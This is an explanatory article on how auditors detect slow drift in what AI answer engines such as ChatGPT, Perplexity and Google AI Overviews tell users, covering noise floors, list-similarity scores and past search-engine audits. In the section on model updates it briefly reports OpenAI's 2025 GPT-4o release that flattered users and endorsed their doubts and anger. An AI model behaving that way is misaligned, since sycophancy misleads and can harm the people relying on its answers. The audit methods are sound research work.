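# Detecting slow drift in what AI answer engines tell people

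## Answer engines and why their answers change

An AI answer engine replies to a question with written text, often after searching the web, and usually lists sources. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and xAI's Grok. Google runs two: AI Overviews, the summaries on its ordinary search pages, and AI Mode, which handles longer and more exploratory questions. Unlike a classic search engine, which returns links for the user to read, an answer engine picks the pages and writes the conclusion itself. Its operator can therefore change what people learn about a subject by altering any of several hidden parts, and most users have no earlier answer to compare with the new one.

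Outsiders look for such changes by means of an audit: a test of a system from outside, in which the auditor sends controlled inputs and analyses what comes back. The usual instrument is a question panel, a fixed set of questions that the auditor puts to the same systems again and again. Each date or time slot on which the panel runs is an occasion, and each single request for an answer is a draw. A panel of 50 questions with three draws each yields 150 answers per occasion. The repeated draws may look wasteful, but Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, prove that with one draw per occasion nobody can separate random noise from real change in the sources an engine cites. (They run a company that sells this kind of measurement.)

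### One question on its way through the engine

As an invented example, suppose a parent asks an answer engine in January, "Is fluoride in tap water safe for children?" It answers that fluoride is safe at the recommended level and also prevents tooth decay, citing a national health agency, a dentists' association and a hospital. In June the parent asks the same question, word for word. The engine now answers that most health bodies consider fluoride safe but that the question remains contested. It cites the dentists' association, a newspaper and a campaign group, and no longer mentions tooth decay.

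The engine's operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the parent's question. It covers matters such as length, tone, contested subjects and what to decline. Adding one line about presenting both sides of health disputes could produce the June answer. Whether outsiders would learn of the change depends on the company. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing their system prompts, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as publishing none.

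Even the published prompts have gaps. Anthropic states on its page *System prompts* that, for each current model, it publishes only the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used with search turned on, which matter most for an answer engine. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt history published by xAI, the other company that publishes its prompts, did not contain a line that xAI had blamed for antisemitic output from Grok.

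Next the engine determines whether to search and what to search for, which is usually not the user's exact words. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers and may send more after the first results arrive. The user's approximate location and saved memories from earlier chats can shape those queries. For the fluoride question, a single extra search for "fluoride risks" would bring in quite different pages.

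Outsiders see little of this. Mehri and colleagues examined 179 responses from Google's Gemini model with search in July 2026 and found that 108 exposed no search queries. ChatGPT usually exposed one, which they treat as a lower bound on the number it ran.

The searches then run against an index, a stored and ranked copy of the web. Google uses its own Search index and ranking systems. OpenAI depends partly on other companies. Its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a supplier for those customers, so a change in Bing's ranking could alter a ChatGPT answer even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The rules for which sites can appear in answers can also change. An earlier version of Google's guidance, *AI features and your website*, set no technical requirements beyond those for an ordinary search result with a text preview. Google's current guide also requires the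 site to be included in generative AI features through Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. A reader of the answers would see only that some sites were missing, though comparing the two pages would reveal the new rule.

The engine then selects which of the returned pages to credit. This stage is the most opaque, because the pages listed under an answer may not be the ones used to produce it. Google says that its models find more supporting pages while a response is being generated. In the ChatGPT responses that Mehri and colleagues captured, only 5 of 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results exposed in the same responses. An auditor can record which sources the parent saw, but can't see the candidates that the engine considered and dropped.

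A language model writes an answer engine's text, and companies announce most new models. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) covered one such switch on 5 May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default. Paying users could keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. During such a period, two people who ask the same question on the same day may get answers from different models.

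An answer engine may also show no answer, whether or not it has written one. Google intends AI Overviews to appear only where they add something and where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". If Google changed that threshold, the fluoride summary could disappear. The parent would notice that it was missing but wouldn't be told why.

Finally, an engine can change how it displays its answers. On 6 May 2026, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google was changing how it shows links in AI answers, including by placing more links beside the text they support. Google gave no rollout details for most of the new link features, as Search Engine Journal reported in *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. An auditor who counts links per answer would have recorded a rise in citations that spring even if the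 wording of every answer had stayed the same.

### Seven explanations for the June answer

Answers can differ by chance even when nothing has changed. A language model picks each word from a range of probable ones, so the parent could have received both answers on the same January morning. Mehri and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google AI Overviews three times a day on six days, and found that answers to two identical requests on the same day shared only about two thirds of their cited web addresses. This same-day agreement is the noise floor, the baseline for judging whether answers have changed over time.

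The operator may also have installed a new model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an update on 3 March 2026 brought "richer and better-contextualized results" from web searches and cut unnecessary caveats, so one release changed both the sources and the tone. Some updates are not announced in advance. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. An auditor who ran a panel every Wednesday would have missed this version entirely. OpenAI later promised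 to announce even subtle updates.

Even after the promise, OpenAI has explained a change weeks late. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that one of its models spends reasoning before it answers, and mistakenly included users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. OpenAI explained this in an entry in its notes dated 4 February, the day it fixed the mistake.

New instructions can change an engine's answers just as a new model can, and they cost the operator far less. OpenAI announced on 22 January 2026 that it was changing the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational, but did not include the text. When the text is public, the changes are easy to connect with answers. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes new instructions for Anthropic's Claude to keep caveats brief, and new permission to refuse a bare yes or no on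 contested issues. A parent who demanded a "yes or no" about fluoride might well get a different reply with those lines in place.

A change in the search layer alters what reaches the model without changing the model or its instructions. The engine might fan a question out into different searches, use a new search supplier, or rank results differently. The web can also change while the engine stays the same. For example, the hospital may have put its fluoride page behind a login in March, and the campaign group may have published thirty new pages. The facts can change too. If a regulator had lowered the recommended fluoride level in April, a good engine should answer differently in June.

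The seventh cause is the auditor's own tools and habits, which help produce the record. Mehri and colleagues use the term capture path for the route by which an answer is collected. It includes the engine, interface or API (the programmers' access route), location, settings, data provider and parser (the program that extracts links from the page). Any of these can change. If a request fails and the auditor scores the failure as "source not cited", the source appears to drop out and then return. Anthropic's system prompt updates don't apply to its API, so an auditor who switches from the Claude app to the API stops receiving them. Heavy use can also change what is being measured. In March 2026 OpenAI began moving paying users from GPT-5.4 Thinking to a smaller model once they reached their usage limit, so running a large panel from one account could change the model under test.

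In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Both runs on a given day used the same order of items, and the order changed from day to day. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the reshuffled list, and one day of news could hardly explain it.

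### Chance, step and drift

Two dates cannot show what kind of change took place. Suppose an auditor takes 100 draws of the fluoride question each month and counts how many describe the safety of fluoride as contested. Here are three invented series:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 40 | 44 | 37 | 42 | 38 | 41 |
| Step change | 40 | 44 | 37 | 69 | 72 | 70 |
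| Drift | 40 | 47 | 51 | 60 | 63 | 71 |

In the top row, the engine behaves the same way throughout and the counts fluctuate around 40. The middle row has a step change in April. A step change is a sudden, lasting change in the answers, which a new model version can cause. Drift is a gradual, lasting change in the distribution of answers to the same question.

Drift is the hardest change to detect because each monthly step can be too small to distinguish from chance. If the true rate is 40% and the draws are independent, a count out of 100 has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 points. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 7 points, so a cautious auditor would want a gap of roughly 14 points before ruling out chance. No monthly rise in the bottom row exceeds 9 points. Someone who compares each month only with the one before would report "no significant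 change" five times in a row, even though the rate rose by 31 points over the whole period.

The clearest step in Vasilyev's data came from the French company Mistral, whose chat interface moved to a new version on 27 September 2026. Average confidence in the scores for presidential actions, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and the comments on them grew from 31 characters to 90. Users would mainly have noticed a renamed menu option. Vasilyev also plotted how much answers differed against the number of days between them. Mistral's curve rose steadily, as it would with drift, but the daily values show that this one step caused most of the increase.

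For the other configurations, the slow component was small. The average difference in scores between two runs grew by 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap between them increased from one day to 25 days. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points.

Some changes are temporary. On five days in mid-September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments, then returned to its usual level on the day its successor appeared. Vasilyev found no documented change that explained the episode. Such an episode is neither a step nor drift, but an auditor who tests only a few times can mistake it for either if one of the tests falls within it.

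### What can drift

The fluoride answer changed in three respects, and an auditor has to measure each of them separately.

Framing covers emphasis, stance and hedging, and it changes when, for example, an answer that said "safe" now says "contested". Hedging is the easiest of these to count. On the days when Opus 5 behaved unusually, Vasilyev found words such as "uncertain" or "disputed" in 12.5% of comments on presidential actions, about twice the usual share.

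An engine's sourcing, meaning which pages it cites, can change while its wording stays the same, as when it cites a newspaper instead of a health agency for the same sentence. Instructions can affect sourcing directly. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the system prompt for Claude's Fable 5.1 model named three harm-reduction websites where the model can send people who ask about drug dosing. It was the first Claude prompt on record to include addresses outside Anthropic's own sites.

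Omissions range from a dropped fact to a refusal or a missing AI Overview. A refusal is easy to see, but an auditor can detect a missing sentence about tooth decay only by keeping an earlier answer or writing down beforehand what a complete answer should contain. A monitor that scores only tone will rate a shorter, blander answer as stable.

Sometimes an answer should change. If the regulator did lower the recommended level in April, an engine that still gave its January answer in June would be wrong, yet it would get a high stability score. Willison describes how Claude's prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model's training data ended too early for it to get this right unaided. Anthropic deleted the line for Opus 4.7, which had newer data. An alarm for deleted political statements would have flagged this deletion, even though it was routine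 maintenance.

Even in a health answer, dropping caveats may be an improvement if they were empty. An auditor therefore has to establish that the answers changed by more than chance, then judge the new answer against what was known on the day the engine gave it. That judgment requires a dated record of the evidence as well as of the answers.

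## What audits of web search engines learned about measuring change

Ordinary search engines also return different results for the same query, so researchers auditing them had to separate real change from chance long before answer engines became common. Most of their methods also apply to answer engines, except where they depend on the output being a list.

### Two identical accounts as a control

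Around 2012, a common worry about web search was the "filter bubble", in which a search engine shows each person only what its algorithm predicts that person wants. Comparing two people's results for the same query is a poor test for this, because the results can differ even when the engine has personalized nothing. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, lists the reasons. The engine keeps updating its index, and its data centres hold slightly different copies. It also estimates each user's location from their internet address and runs A/B tests, in which some users get altered results so that the company can see whether they click more. On Google, one search could also affect the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", Google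 included results about the clothing chain's shops in Hawaii. This effect stopped after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between queries.

They used a duplicate account to measure the remaining noise. To test whether Google personalizes by gender, they created a "female", a "male" and an "other" account, plus a second "female" account identical to the first. All four sent the same query at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses, to the same Google server address. Any difference between the two "female" accounts had to be noise. They counted a difference between the "female" and "male" accounts as personalization only to the extent that it exceeded that noise.

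The researchers applied the same logic to real people. They paid 200 Google users to run 80 searches through a proxy, a relay server the researchers controlled. For each query, the proxy also sent the same search from two fresh accounts. On average, the users' results differed from the fresh accounts' results 11.7 percentage points more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other. The figure was 15.8 points for 100 Bing users. With only one fresh account, the researchers could not have subtracted the noise and would have overstated personalization on both engines.

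Hannák and colleagues then looked for the cause, using artificial accounts that ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. Browser, operating system, gender, age, past searches, past clicks and browsing history did not. But Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, ran 150 automated users in 25 US cities for several months and found that Google favoured local news sites and websites the user had visited before. Google may have changed between the two studies. Longer and more realistic histories may also have exposed an effect that 30 days were too short to produce, a possibility Hannák and colleagues had raised.

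In the earlier study, nine of the 22 machines the researchers rented in Amazon's North Virginia data centre received results full of British links, probably because a faulty database placed their internet addresses in the United Kingdom. The team stopped using those nine machines as relays. If they had moved an ongoing monitor onto them halfway through, they would have recorded a large change in Google that had not happened.

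In studies of change over time, the duplicate instead provides a noise floor for each date. The difference between matched accounts that search at the same moment never shows drift, because a change in the engine affects them all. Measuring the noise floor requires a score for how similar two lists are.

### Jaccard similarity and rank-biased overlap

The simplest score is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

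J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the invented fluoride example, the January answer cited a health agency, a dentists' association and a hospital, in that order. The June answer cited the dentists' association, a newspaper and a campaign group. The two lists contain five different sources and share one, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/5, or 0.2. The score falls by more than the share of items replaced. Replacing one item in a list of ten lowers it from 1 to 9/11, or 0.82, and replacing five lowers it to 0.33.

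Jaccard similarity ignores order, although people pay most attention to the top of a list. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account. It goes down both lists together and, at each depth d, computes the agreement A_d, which is the share of the top d items that the lists have in common. It then adds up these agreements with weights that shrink by a constant factor p at each step. In the definition that *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) gives, slightly rearranged:

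RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + …)

A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few items, while a p close to 1 spreads it further down. In the fluoride lists, the top sources differ, so A₁ = 0. Among the top two, the lists share the dentists' association, so A₂ = 1/2. Among the top three, they share only that source, so A₃ = 1/3. With p = 0.9, the sum through the third item is 0.1 × (0 + 0.45 + 0.27), or about 0.07.

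The formula continues to infinite depth, but the lists end after three items, and auditors handle the missing tail in different ways. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how visible sources are in AI search, stops at a fixed depth and treats the result as a lower bound. Another method assumes that the agreement at the last depth would have continued for ever. For the fluoride lists that adds A₃p³, or 0.24, and raises the score to 0.32. The choice matters a great deal when lists are short:

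| Compared with the January list | Jaccard | RBO, cut off at depth 3 | RBO, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources, same order | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Same sources, reverse order | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| June list | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Under the cut-off version, two identical lists score 0.27 if they contain three sources, 0.47 if they contain six and 0.65 if they contain ten. If an engine starts citing six sources where it used to cite three, and the auditor always cuts off at the end of the list, the score will rise and the auditor may mistake the rise for greater consistency. Answer engines do change how many links they show, so anyone who publishes an RBO trend should state which version they used and how long the lists were.

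Hannák and colleagues measured the noise floor in a seven-day pilot by comparing two identically configured browsers that searched Google at the same time. The browsers' results had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.998. In a separate experiment, similarity from one day to the next was about 0.9, so nearly all of the daily turnover was real change, at Google or on the web. The order of results was noisier. Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when two lists have the same order, averaged 0.88 between the simultaneous browsers and about 0.5 between consecutive days.

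They also found that the daily rate of change was roughly constant, so comparing each date only with the one before would hide drift here too. If Google replaced one of ten results every week with a page it had never shown before, each week's results would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 with the previous week's, and a chart of those scores would be flat. Similarity to the first week's results, however, would fall to 0.33 after five weeks and to zero after ten. *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results* (2018), a study of politics-related queries, avoids this problem by plotting each set of results against both the previous set and the earliest one, which requires no extra data.

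### Following results for months

For *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Park and colleagues collected Google results every day for the six months before the 2018 US midterm elections. They searched for every candidate for federal office and gathered more than four million web addresses. Daily collection lets an auditor see which patterns last, whereas a single snapshot just before the vote would have mixed Google's usual treatment of candidates with whatever was in the news that day.

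Stanford University's *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find* (2019) describes how the team measured partisanship using existing scores for news outlets. The scores came from the behaviour of about 44,000 Twitter users. An outlet counted as more conservative if people who retweeted Donald Trump shared it more than people who retweeted Hillary Clinton did. The distribution of sources looked similar for candidates of both parties. Sitting members and their challengers differed more, with much more partisan results for the challengers.

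That difference can mislead anyone who tracks an average. Of more than 3,000 candidates, only 878 reached the general election ballot. If an auditor averaged each week's results over the candidates still running, the losing challengers would drop out after the primaries, and the results would appear to become more moderate even if Google had changed nothing. Using a fixed list of names avoids this.

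The score also covers only part of what a searcher sees. Metaxa and colleagues left out social media, campaign websites and encyclopedias because a partisanship score would mean little for those sources. *Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a later audit of searches for members of Congress, found that Google ranked politicians' own social media, government and personal pages above news outlets. A shift from news towards pages that politicians control would change what voters learn but could leave the average score of the remaining news sources unchanged.

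Daily collection may still be too slow during fast-moving events. For the 2020 US election, Ulloa et al. (2023), in *Novelty in news search*, had 240 automated agents collect results from five search engines about every 21 minutes. They used only nine queries, three of them on stable topics where little news was likely. Such queries help to distinguish changes caused by the engine from those caused by events. If results for a stable topic change as much as results for the election, news is a poor explanation for the change.

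Product searches present another difficulty because websites try to influence the ranking. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the top 20 results for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected results on 24 August 2022, then roughly every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. They also archived the linked pages so they could measure content as well as ranking. Their main indicator was affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader buys the product.

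To judge whether a level was high, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine with a simple, known ranking method and a frozen collection of 200 million web pages. Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Startpage's results and 42% of Bing's, compared with 18% of ChatNoir's and about 2% of the frozen collection as a whole. The commercial engines therefore returned more of this content than topic matching alone would explain, although the frozen collection may contain fewer reviews. The baseline supplied 122,000 results in total, fewer than a single collection from one commercial engine, so it can be used to compare levels but not to track how the live web changed during the year.

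Google announced several changes to its ranking during the year studied. After these updates, spam sites often vanished and the number of affiliate links fell, but affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next update. An auditor who collected results only twice would have concluded that Google was getting worse if the first collection came just after an update and the second just before the next, and that it was improving if the first came just before an update and the second just after. Over the whole year, Google's results seemed to improve somewhat on affiliate spam, while vocabulary became more repetitive on all three engines.

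Despite the archive and the short intervals, Bevendorff and colleagues could not explain some of the largest changes. Two Google updates, in August and September 2022, together had the strongest effect, but both fell within the two-month gap between the first and second collections, so their effects cannot be separated. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%. Microsoft says less than Google about its updates, and the researchers could not tell whether Bing had cracked down on spam or Google's updates had driven the spam sites out of business. DuckDuckGo showed the same fall, but its results were almost identical to Bing's, so this did not independently confirm the change.

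Their website labels could also go out of date. They classed the most common sites as magazines, spam and so on, based on what each site contained when it first appeared. But they also observed that some spam sites had started as apparently genuine review sites before switching to mass-produced product lists. Such a site would keep its original, non-spam label after the switch. A monitor that rates an answer engine's sources has the same problem if it rates each website only once.

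Totals and averages can understate how much has changed. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examines the banners with which Google warned users about low-quality results. In the first collection, 301 queries had a banner. By the second, 154 of them had lost it and 74 others had gained one, so the total fell by only 80 although 228 queries had changed. Over the same months, most of the links also changed, but the average quality of the websites barely did. When the researchers repeated the 301 queries about every four and a half hours, they found that banners also appeared and disappeared over short periods. Some of the apparent change between the two collections may therefore have been short-term fluctuation.

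### Whose searches does a panel represent?

All of these audits used queries that the researchers chose. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, later published in *Nature*, recorded what people saw when they searched for their own purposes. Volunteers in the United States installed a browser extension that saved a copy of each Google results page. In 2018 it captured about 105,000 pages from 276 people, and in 2020 about 228,000 pages from 459 people. (The published version has slightly smaller samples, with 275 and 418 participants, as Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*, reports.)

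The researchers distinguished exposure, meaning the results on the page, from follows, meaning the results that people clicked, and from overall engagement, meaning everything they visited on the web. They scored news sites from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for sites that only Republicans shared. They then calculated the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

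| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The top row shows that Google showed the two groups much more similar news than they went on to read. Even the small gap in exposure came largely from differences in what people typed and in their demographics. Someone who had only browsing histories would have seen only the bottom row, and might have blamed Google for the larger gap in what the groups read.

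The middle row is weak evidence of a trend because the team changed how they collected the data. In 2018 they took clicks from Google's activity history. Google then changed that system in a way that no longer suited their method, so in 2020 they tracked the active browser tab instead. The fall from 0.106 to 0.096 could come from the participants, the search engine or the new tracking method.

Real searches show what a particular group of volunteers saw, but people change their queries from month to month, so a difference in exposure may reflect the queries rather than the engine. A fixed panel of queries avoids this problem, but its results are only as relevant as the queries in it. Hannák and colleagues took most of theirs from Google's list of the most popular searches of 2011, which guaranteed that many people had used them. Bevendorff and colleagues worked through product catalogues,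 which gave broad coverage but included queries that few people probably search for, such as "best anvils". Their findings apply to product reviews and are little evidence of whether Google has become worse at anything else.

Political audits have tended to be narrower. According to *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), many of them search for candidates' names around an election. That suits a candidate who wants to know whether Google treats both parties alike, but balanced results about a senator don't help a voter find out where or how to vote. *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines* argues for starting from what the public wants to know instead, and draws on a survey that asked eligible US voters what they wanted to know before the 2018 elections.

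How much other settings matter also depends on the query. Hannák and colleagues found that location changed Google's results, and their clearest examples involved shops. Wan and colleagues found that location made little difference to searches for members of Congress. An auditor who wants to save money by using a single location can check whether location changes the answers to the panel's own questions before relying on either result.

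### Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini compared

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to answer engines. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they sent 11,500 queries to ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model they connected to web search. The queries included 5,000 real searches, along with debate questions, product searches, local searches and long explanatory questions from Reddit.

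Google showed an AI Overview for 65.6% of all the queries, but for only 51.5% of the real searches. Phrasing made an even larger difference. Product searches typed as keywords, such as "star lamp projector galaxy", produced an AI Overview 17.4% of the time. When the researchers turned such searches into full questions, such as which projector is best for a small room, the rate was 92%. A panel of only full questions would therefore greatly overstate how often shoppers see AI-written text.

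For the 7,439 queries where all three systems returned sources, the researchers compared the lists:

| Systems compared | Jaccard | RBO (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Each system returned about nine sources per query, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 means that an AI Overview and the results beneath it shared roughly three. The two AI systems resembled each other least, even though both come from Google and use similar models, so neither can stand in for the other.

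To establish a noise floor for these numbers, the researchers sent each query in a sample of 100 twice at the same time, with the same device type and location, just as Hannák and colleagues had done with their duplicate accounts. The Jaccard similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The difference between systems is thus far larger than chance variation. But two simultaneous Gemini runs share only about six of ten sources, so a single pair of runs months apart could reveal only a drastic change.

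The designs behind the 0.78 for Google Search and the 0.998 from Hannák's pilot differ too much for the gap to show that Google has become much less consistent. Hannák and colleagues directed all their traffic to one Google address. Grossman and colleagues collected their results through SerpAPI, a commercial service that sends searches on the customer's behalf, and ordinary differences between data centres may have remained in their figure. The noise floor depends on how results are collected as well as on the engine, so each new monitor has to measure its own.

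The repeated runs also show which settings to hold fixed. Changing the location from Newark to Austin lowered the similarity of AI Overviews only from 0.66 to 0.64. Changing from mobile to desktop lowered it to 0.55, partly because the mobile version cited more sources. The researchers also made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark. For AI Overviews, the RBO between the results for the original and edited queries was 0.49, against 0.69 for two runs of the same query. For ordinary search it fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and for Gemini only from 0.52 to 0.50. Tidying the punctuation of a question panel halfway through a year will therefore make AI Overviews appear to change.

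Grossman and colleagues also tested whether SerpAPI's results matched what a real user would see. One of them ran the 100 queries by hand in a signed-in browser and compared the sources with those from SerpAPI. For AI Overviews, the RBO was 0.67, the same as between two SerpAPI runs, so the match was reasonably close.

That check was valid at the time of the study but may not be now. *User First Intelligence*, a study of search analytics from November 2026, cites trade-press reports that since September Google has served altered result pages to software it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing the tracked sites with social media and forum sites. It also reports that one tracking company found such pages in 8% of its collections, while another put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the data provider. An auditor who collected through an affected provider would have recorded a sudden rise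 of forums in Google's results that ordinary users never saw. Repeating the hand-run comparison at each collection, even for ten queries, might catch this.

### Where the methods stop working for prose

The experimental controls from search audits transfer to answer engines almost unchanged. Auditors can still run simultaneous duplicates, fix the device and location, keep the wording exact, and check results against a real browser. They can also prevent one search from affecting the next by starting a new chatbot conversation for every draw and turning memory off. Scoring is the first part of the method that is difficult to transfer.

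Search results can be matched exactly between two pages, but sentences are harder to match because the same claim can be worded in different ways. Grossman and colleagues compared the texts of answers with the same Jaccard formula, applied to words after reducing them to their stems. This roughly measures rewording but does not measure changes in meaning. "Fluoride is safe for children" and "Fluoride is not safe for children" share five of six words and score 0.83. "Kids can drink it without known harm" means much the same as the first sentence but scores zero against it. A monitor that relied on word overlap would flag the harmless paraphrase and miss the reversal.

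Tracking sources instead of text solves only part of the problem. Query edits that changed an AI Overview's sources more also tended to change its text more, with a correlation of 0.62. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in source overlap account for about 38% of the variation in text overlap for AI Overviews, and 30% for Gemini. The rest has other causes, including how the model selects and words its material.

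One AI Overview in the study shows how much can depend on that selection. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, the researchers searched for who had won. The AI Overview said Paul had won and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said so. Earlier audits scored websites for partisanship and quality, which assumes that a link represents the content of the page. But an AI answer can take its conclusion from one sentence on one page, while the other citations make the source list look reputable.

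Order is also less informative. A search page has a clear first result, which most people see. An answer may attach three links to one sentence and none to the next, so an auditor who ranks them has to invent some of the order before calculating RBO. Grossman and colleagues note that AI Overviews display three sources automatically, while readers have to click to see the others. Recording which sources are visible without a click is closer to what Robertson and colleagues meant by exposure. But an answer engine mainly exposes people to its text, which they read whether or not they follow any link.

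Google almost always returns a page of links, so search auditors could compare the results of nearly every query over time. AI answers are missing more often. Grossman and colleagues had to drop about a third of their queries from the source comparison, mostly because Google had shown no AI Overview. Such gaps do little harm in a single comparison, but they can distort a series. If Google stopped showing AI Overviews for the most contentious questions, the remaining answers would look calmer on average. Auditors therefore have to report missing answers separately and, for trends in content, compare the same questions on both dates.

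Someone has to interpret an engine's answers to tell whether it takes sides. Grossman and colleagues counted an answer to a debate question as taking a stance if it began by affirming or denying the proposition, even if it presented both sides later. By this rule, 33.4% of AI Overviews took a stance, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The count is easy to repeat, but a new instruction to avoid opening with "yes" or "no" could lower the count sharply without changing the argument that follows.

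Bevendorff and colleagues faced a milder version of this when they decided which pages were product reviews. They searched the headings for phrases such as "top picks". This rule was right 79% of the time when compared with hand-labelled pages, but it always classified the same page the same way. Judging the stance of a paragraph usually takes a person or another language model, and the standards of either can change during the year in which the auditor is measuring the engine.

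## Three audits in which the scoring method shaped the trend

The rule used to turn answers into scores can itself create a trend. It may suit one version of a model better than the next, or count very different answers as the same. The answers changed in all three audits below, but the measured size of the change depended on the scoring method, and in two audits its direction did too.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

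In the summer of 2023, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 were convinced that it had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. OpenAI offered dated copies, or snapshots, of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 through its API, so the paper could compare the March and June versions of each on the same questions. One test had 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step and finish with "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

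In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University noticed that all 500 test numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. A model that switches from always guessing "yes" to always guessing "no" will fall from 100% to zero on a test made only of primes, but it would score 50% both times on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

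The March answers appeared to show their reasoning. In one, GPT-4 listed every prime it needed to check as a divisor of 19997 and then concluded that none of them divided it, without doing any division. The June version left out such steps, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to 3.8, about the length of "[No]".

In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If half of the numbers were prime and the scores on primes were the same as in the first version, the March model would have got about 70% of the composites right and the June model nearly all of them. The June score is therefore about what a model would get by always answering "not prime". The March score is well above guessing, which doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all four models were equally bad.

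The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that shortcuts such as looking at the last digit wouldn't help. The revised paper's composites included easier numbers such as 4323, which is divisible by 3. The March version got that one wrong, but small factors may have helped it with others. The same two snapshots show a fall of 95 points, a fall of 33 points or hardly any fall, depending on which numbers the auditor picks.

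Some of GPT-3.5's apparent improvement on the prime-number questions came from a change in the order of its answer and reasoning. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct conclusion that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues scored the opening "No", so these responses counted as wrong. By June it reasoned first and answered afterwards.

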